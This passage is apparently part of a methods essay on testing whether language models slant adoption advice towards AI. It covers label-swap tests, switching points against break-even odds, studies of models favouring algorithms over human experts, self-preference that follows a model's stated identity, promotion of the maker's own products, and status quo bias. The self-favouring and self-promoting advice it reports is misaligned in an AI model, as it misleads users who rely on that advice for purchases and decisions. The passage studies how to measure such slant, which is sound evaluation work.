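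The analyst then varies the stated chance of success from 5% to 60% in steps of five points, and words the prompt several ways at each step. The model should advise against the project at low chances and recommend it at high ones. The switching point is the chance at which it recommends adoption in half of the runs. For example, if it recommends adoption in 40% of runs when the chance is 20%, and in 60% of runs when the chance is 25%, the switching point is about 22.5%.

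This helps with the problem in the biographies, where the model was too certain for a small shift to change its answer. Any lean towards AI should show up somewhere along the range, because the model is close to undecided at some chance of success. It also works for proprietary models that don't provide the answer probabilities needed to calculate the measure *d*.

Suppose the correct point to switch to "adopt" is 25%, and the model switches at 25% for AI but at 35% for other software. The model does favour AI over other software, but its advice about AI is correct. Its error is rejecting other software projects that are worth trying.

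The same gap can come from very different mistakes.

| Switching point for AI | Switching point for other software | Gap | What is wrong, if break-even is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 10 points | It rejects worthwhile software projects |
| 15% | 25% | 10 points | It recommends AI projects that lose money |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | It is too keen on AI and too cautious about software |
| 35% | 35% | None | It rejects worthwhile projects of both kinds |

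A developer who saw only the gap in the top row might train the model to be stricter about AI, which would move the model to the bottom row. It would then pass the swap test but give worse advice. The developer needs the break-even point to decide which of the two switching points should move.

The analyst should also vary the payoff. The break-even probability rises to 50% if success returns 200 and falls to 10% if success returns 1,000. If a model still switches at 25% for AI, its advice isn't based on comparing costs with returns, and its apparent accuracy in the original case was a coincidence. A model that switches at 50% for every technology and every payoff may just be recommending whatever will probably succeed.

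A switching point doesn't show how strongly the advice depends on the evidence. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for African American ones. Similarly, as the chance of success rises, a model might go from never recommending ordinary software to always recommending it, but only from recommending AI 40% of the time to recommending it 60% of the time. Both could have a switching point of 25%, but the AI advice would be much worse because it would recommend many poor projects and reject many good ones. The analyst should therefore report the whole curve, showing how often the model recommends each technology at each chance of success.

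The test may also become an arithmetic exercise. A capable model may multiply 0.30 by 400, subtract 100 and recommend the project whatever the technology is. This would show that the model can ignore the label when it has all the numbers, but users seldom supply them. Some prompts should therefore place the figures among ordinary business details, as a manager's email might, and others should give a range for the payoff.

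### The nearest published tests

No published study seems to have swapped AI for other technologies in adoption advice while stating the costs and payoffs. The closest is a delegation experiment in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026). Eight models saw ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and had to bet $100 on which would predict better next time. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers randomly varied whether the human or the algorithm was the more accurate one, so an unbiased model would have chosen each equally often.

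The models chose the better predictor more reliably when it was the algorithm. The study's regression implies that, on a typical task, the smaller models picked the better predictor about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm and 31% when it was the human. For the larger models, the figures were about 97% and 68%. The difference disappeared when Bo and colleagues described both predictors as algorithms, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused it.

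The same eight models were also asked directly how much they trusted human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, with no information about performance. All eight gave human experts higher trust ratings on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. An analyst who used only that question would have concluded the opposite, that the models were slanted against algorithms.

Those results date from mid-2024. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the work with six newer models, which were much better at betting on the stronger predictor. A preference for algorithms remained, but it was smaller and only borderline significant. In the direct ratings, the average gap between humans and algorithms had almost disappeared, and the newer models rated the algorithm higher more often than the older ones had. A swap test of adoption advice might well show the same pattern, with little slant when the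 prompt includes the figures and more when it doesn't.

The technology's name also affected the 2024 ratings. The models gave higher trust ratings to an "expert algorithm" than to an "algorithm", and lower ones to an "LLM agent". Anyone testing adoption advice should try several names for the same product, such as "AI tool", "machine learning software" and "chatbot", before drawing a conclusion about AI in general.

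Mao and colleagues studied AI adoption more directly, but their comparison was less like a swap. They used GPT-4o to simulate company boards that voted on proposals, some to hand executive decisions to AI agents and others to make ordinary operational changes. Boards whose members had a neutral attitude to AI approved the AI proposals 17 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones. For boards whose instructions didn't mention AI, the difference was less than one point. Since the AI proposals and the ordinary ones were different plans, neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

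### Is it AI or anything new?

Comparing AI with only one other technology can't show what the model is responding to. If the model switches its advice at 25% for AI and 35% for cloud software, the advice may be slanted towards AI, or it may be slanted against something about cloud software, such as monthly fees. Adding outsourcing and extra staff to the comparison makes the result easier to interpret.

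| AI | Cloud software | Outsourcing | Extra staff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 35% | 35% | The model favours AI |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% | It favours technology over labour |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% | It is reluctant to recommend hiring |

Only the top row supports a claim about AI specifically. A test that compared AI only with extra staff would show the same ten-point gap in all three rows, and a critic worried about automation would probably choose that test.

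Even the top row doesn't rule out a preference for novelty, because cloud software, outsourcing and hiring are all familiar. Romasanta and colleagues describe models' strategic advice as biased towards popular managerial trends, and AI is the most popular current trend. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that their salary results might similarly reflect enthusiasm for high technology in general, so they then compared AI degree programmes only with other computing programmes.

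The analyst can separate the effect of AI from that of novelty by using four prompts, which describe a newly launched AI product, an AI product that has been on the market for ten years, a new product without AI, and an established product without AI. If the model switches at 25% for both new products and at 35% for both established ones, it favours novelty, and it appeared to favour AI only because most AI products are new. If it switches at 25% for both AI products and at 35% for the other two, novelty doesn't explain the difference.

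The distinction affects what a developer should do. If a model favors new technology in general, training it to be more cautious about AI would not remove that bias, and it might recommend the next fashionable technology just as strongly.

### When the prompt leaves out the payoff

Most people who ask for advice don't know the chance of success, so a test that always states it would miss how models usually give advice. But if the prompt omits it, the model has to estimate it, and there may be good reasons for the estimate to differ between technologies.

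Suppose the model assumes the same cost and payoff as before and estimates that 35% of AI scheduling tools succeed, compared with 20% of ordinary scheduling packages. The break-even probability is 25%, so it should recommend the AI tool and advise against the ordinary one. Its answer would change every time the analyst swapped the label, and each answer would follow from its estimates. The swap test can't show whether those estimates are accurate.

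The analyst can at least check whether the model's beliefs about each technology explain the gap between its recommendations. In separate conversations, the model estimates each technology's chance of success, cost and payoff, and the analyst works out how many recommendations those estimates justify. Suppose they justify recommending AI to 60 firms and ordinary software to 50, but the model recommends AI to 75 and software to 50. The estimates don't explain 15 of the AI recommendations. The remaining gap of ten firms follows from the estimates, so the analyst needs to check those against official records, past projects or experts' estimates.

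Some swaps avoid the difficulty because the detail that changes can't affect the right answer. In *Value Leakage*, for example, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and changed only the company in which the user might invest. Swapping AI for other software can change the right answer, because the technology is part of what the user is asking about.

Identical treatment can also be a mistake. Suppose AI tools succeed 20% of the time and ordinary software 40%, with the same cost and payoff as before. The AI tool loses 20 on average and the ordinary software gains 60. A model that recommends both to every firm shows no gap in a swap test, even though each of its AI recommendations loses money on average.

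## Changing the adviser's identity or the wording of the choice

A swap test is easier to interpret when it changes a detail that can't affect the right answer, such as which company's model is giving the advice. If a model's answers change systematically with such a detail, its advice must be slanted in at least one version of the prompt.

Suppose a model recommends a tool to 75 firms in 100 under one version of the prompt and to 55 under the other. If the right number is 75, the second version is 20 too low. If it is 65, both are off by 10. Whatever the right number is, at least one version is off by 10 or more, which is half the gap. The test therefore sets a minimum size for the slant without an outside standard, but it can't show which version is wrong. If the right number is 90, both versions recommend the tool too rarely. As with any swap test, a model also passes if it is wrong by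 the same amount in the same direction under both versions.

### Telling a model which model it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words ("peace", "joy") and bad words ("war", "agony"), and writes one of the names after each word. Its score is the share of words it assigns in its own favour, so 50% means no preference. GPT-4o scored 98% against Gemini on ChatGPT's public website but 53% through OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to build on the model.

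The researchers suspected that the cause was the system prompt, the instructions that a company or developer places before a conversation. On the website, this prompt apparently begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. The interface supplies no such line, and GPT-4o readily answered there that it was Claude. The team then added a line giving the model either its true identity or a false one.

| Preference measured | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
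|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |

The preference followed the stated identity in three of the four rows and fell to roughly even in the other. Even when the system prompt identified GPT-4o as "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, GPT-4o assigned 99.9% of the words in Kingo's favour. Training data can't explain that preference, because it contained nothing about Kingo.

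To test whether merely mentioning a name makes a model favour it, the team told models which model they were *not*. With one wording, GPT-4o's score in favour of GPT was 42% when it was told it wasn't ChatGPT and 77% when it was told it wasn't Gemini, as we would expect if identity mattered. With another wording, the scores were 50% and 38%, the opposite order. All four scores are far from the 0.2% and 94% in the table, so mentioning a name probably explains only a small part of the effect.

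To test something closer to advice than word associations, Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate three things for an organisation: a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another, and security software and a hospital chatbot, each built on one model instead of another. The ratings favoured the option that matched the stated identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. These are GPT-4o's average ratings of the two products on a seven-point scale, with Gemini as the rival.

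| Product | Stated identity | Version built on GPT | Version built on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Security software | Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Hospital chatbot | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Hospital chatbot | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

For the security software, a lead of 0.12 for the GPT version became a lead of 0.28 for the Gemini version. If the stated identity adds the same amount to whichever product matches it, that amount is (0.12 + 0.28)/2, or 0.20 points. The Gemini version then has a remaining lead of 0.08 that doesn't depend on identity, and the experiment can't show whether it deserves that lead.

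The researchers also converted the ratings into the chance that a matching option would get a higher rating than a non-matching one, where 50% means no preference. That chance was 65.6% across all the advice experiments, and 64.9% when they repeated half of the experiments with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The instruction may have failed partly because the model rated only one version in each reply, so it had no second rating to keep consistent with the first.

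GPT-4o's average ratings of the security software stayed between about 5.5 and 5.9 whatever identity the model was given, so a firm would have received mild encouragement every time. The 65.6% is therefore not the share of purchases that would change. Both models are also old. The team chose them partly because newer reasoning models usually know which family they belong to, so it is harder to give them a false identity. The difference between the website and the programming interface may be the more lasting lesson, because a tester who leaves out the system prompt can miss a preference that ordinary users encounter.

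### Recommending the maker's own products

Users normally get advice from a model that has been told its true identity, so the practical question is whether such a model promotes its maker. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) audited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with prompts on coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters. It compared the models' rankings of each company's products with the products' benchmark performance. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models promoted their maker most. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if one ranking in five moved the maker's product up by one place and the rest were accurate.

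The benchmarks give this audit a standard for judging which ranking is wrong, which the identity experiments lack. Such a standard is necessary because a model that recommends its maker's product may be right. For example, *DarkBench* (2025), a set of prompts for detecting manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes the question of which single AI model is the most advanced, and the correct answer may be the maker's own model. But benchmarks measure performance on tests, while a buyer may care more about price or reliability, so advice that departs from the benchmark order isn't always bad.

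Fame could explain some of OpenAI's result. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recommended established coffee machines over rivals with equal specifications, and few AI products are as well known as ChatGPT. An analyst can check this by comparing how OpenAI's models and other companies' models rank OpenAI's products. If OpenAI's models place them 0.4 positions too high and Anthropic's and Google's place them 0.3 too high, only the remaining 0.1 could be due to self-promotion.

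A preference for its own brand affects which AI tool an adviser recommends, while a slant towards AI affects whether it recommends one. Suppose a model that is told it is ChatGPT recommends a GPT-based tool to 45 firms, a Gemini-based tool to 30 and ordinary software to 25. When told it is Gemini, it swaps the first two numbers. Changing the identity moves 15 recommendations from one brand to the other, but the model still recommends AI to 75 firms. That could be far too many, and the test would not detect it, because every identity it uses belongs to an AI model.

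A test for a slant towards AI would have to give the model an identity with no stake in AI, such as a human consultant or an adviser at a company that sells conventional software. If the 75 fell to 60, at least one of the figures would be slanted. The reason would still be uncertain, since the model might just be imitating opinions it associates with consultants. Lehr and colleagues found that self-preference extended beyond the model's own name. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of word choices when told it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told it was Gemini. Self-preference might also extend to AI as a category, but those experiments compared AI companies only with one another.

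### People and algorithms in two formats

The delegation experiment by Bo and colleagues is closer to the question of AI in general, because it compared algorithms with people. In 2024, the models favoured human experts in their trust ratings but algorithms in their bets. On the six tasks that appeared in both formats, the median model sided with the human 2.6 times as often in its ratings as in its bets. The two exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaned towards the algorithm in both formats, and Llama 3.1 8B, which leaned towards the human in both.

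The ratings and the bets differed in more than wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the different methods make direct comparison difficult. Only the bets came with a record of performance, so a model could reasonably rate cardiologists as more trustworthy in general and still bet on an algorithm that had just outperformed one. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the ratings were slanted. The bets are stronger evidence because they have a right answer. The human was the better predictor half the time, so choosing the algorithm in about 70% of bets on student performance and reoffending was a mistake, whatever the ratings were.

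By January 2026 that mistake had mostly disappeared. The regression for the newer models implies that the smaller ones chose the human about 93% of the time when the human was the better predictor, up from 31% in 2024, and chose the algorithm 98% of the time when it was better. The difference between the formats had also partly reversed, with ratings now more favourable to algorithms than bets were.

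Even within the newer models' ratings, averaging the gaps gives a different result from counting the tasks on which each side is rated higher. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other 9. The average gap is zero, but the algorithm is rated higher on two-thirds of the tasks. When a manager asks whether to trust AI with appointments, the question resembles the rating format. When a manager pastes in last year's missed appointments, it resembles the bet. A test of adoption advice should include both formats.

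### Existing plans and new ones

Advice can also depend on whether the prompt describes an option as already in place, as people's judgements do. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy by Changing the Process* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a planned town layout lower than an identical existing one. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used language models to rerun a 1988 experiment by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, which presented each of four ways to split a budget between highways and car safety in turn as the current one. The models were more likely to choose an option when it was presented as current. An expert panel may share this preference for the current option, in which case comparing a model with the panel would hide it.

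A larger study, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes and colleagues, appeared in Environmental Research Communications in 2026. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), it covered 11 models and more than 7,500 queries, each sent to at least six of the models. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, models said "yes" 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% if it was new. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the researchers presented each policy option in turn as the status quo, and that models favored the status quo whether the current policy was good or bad for the climate. Opinions about climate policy therefore can't explain the 36-point gap. If a plan's status makes no difference to its merits,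 the two figures should be equal, so at least one of them is off by 18 points or more.

Anthropocene Magazine also reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 7.5 times 34% is more than 100%. A Russian news report, *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях* (2026), describes it as a ratio of odds in controlled comparisons. The odds ratio for the two overall percentages is

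(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5.

The odds ratio within matched queries can be larger than this. Suppose models approve half the plans 56% of the time when new and 90.5% when existing, and the other half 12% of the time when new and 50.6% when existing. The odds ratio is 7.5 in each half, but the overall approval rates are 34% and about 71%. The two published figures may therefore be compatible, though "twice as often" gives readers a better idea of the size of the difference.

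The wording of the questions could account for some of the gap. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models lean towards "no" even when the question is reversed so that "no" means the opposite. 404 Media reports that this lean was between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points for four models, compared with 4.6 for people. Anthropocene Magazine's examples from the Waterloo study ask whether to implement a new policy or repeal an existing one. A model that answered "no" to everything would reject every new policy and keep every old one, which would look like the strongest possible status quo bias. In the university's account, however, models say "yes" to existing plans. If "yes" always meant support, a lean towards "no" would lower both figures and couldn't produce the gap. Asking both "Should the city keep this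 policy?" and "Should the city repeal it?" would settle whether the wording contributes to the gap.

The right advice may also depend on whether a plan is new or already under way. If a tool costs 100 and returns 400 when it works, buying it breaks even at a 25% chance of success. Once a firm has spent the 100 and needs only another 20 to keep the tool running, the break-even probability falls to 20/400, or 5%. At a 15% chance of success, a model would therefore be right to advise one firm to keep the tool and another not to buy it.

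The study's questions about cars provide some evidence against the idea that models simply favour whatever is new. Models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived where such cars were common, but in almost every region they recommended them less often than people were buying them. AI, however, appeared in three-quarters of the lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected, well above the share of firms that use it. The comparison is loose, because AI could be any one of five items on a list, while an electric car had to be the single recommendation.

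### Crossing AI with what is already in use

Most adoption questions compare a new AI tool with what the firm does now. A model's bias towards existing arrangements can therefore hide a bias towards AI. It can also make a model with no bias about AI seem cautious about it, because the AI tool is the new option. This may explain some of the preference for augmentation in the strategy study by Romasanta and colleagues, since augmentation keeps the present staff.

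Four prompts can separate the two leans. Two are about an AI tool and two are about other software. In each pair, the clinic already uses the tool in one prompt and would be starting to use it in the other. This differs from the earlier comparison of newly launched and established products, because a clinic can adopt a ten-year-old product for the first time.

Future costs have to be equal in all four prompts. For example, each could offer a one-year contract at the same price, with the same chance of success, the same payoff and no installation or removal costs. Where the clinic already uses the tool, its current contract is about to end, so the clinic has to act to keep the tool, just as it would to start using one. PsyPost reports that models showed a strong bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas, and a contract that renewed automatically would mix that bias with a lean towards the existing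 tool. Half the prompts should ask whether the clinic should use the tool next year, and half whether it should go without.

The numbers below are invented, and show how many clinics in 100 each of three models would advise to use the tool.

| Model | AI, new | AI, in use | Other software, new | Other software, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

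The usual comparison, between new AI and other software already in use, makes model A look slightly slanted against AI (60 against 70). But model A favours AI by 20 when both tools are new (60 against 40) and when both are in use (90 against 70). The usual comparison hides this because model A also favours tools in use over new ones by 30. Model B looks heavily slanted against AI in the usual comparison (50 against 80), but it treats AI and other software identically and favours only what the clinic already has.

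Model C matches model A on new tools but shows no preference for AI among tools in use. It encourages clinics to start using AI without being any keener that they continue. The analyst can measure this pattern by subtracting one gap from the other:

(60 − 40) − (70 − 70) = 20.

For model A, the same calculation gives zero. This difference between gaps is harder to estimate than the average lean. With 100 separate clinics per prompt, the margin of error is about 10 points either way for the average lean towards AI and about 20 for the difference between gaps. Reducing the larger margin to 10 points would take about four times as many clinics.

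As with the switching points, the analyst needs an outside standard to decide which of the numbers should change.

A lean towards existing arrangements will also favour AI more often as adoption spreads. When a clinic that already has an AI tool considers replacing it with ordinary software, the usual comparison for model B is 80 for the AI tool against 50 for the software. Model B would then appear slanted towards AI by 30 points, although none of its four numbers had changed.
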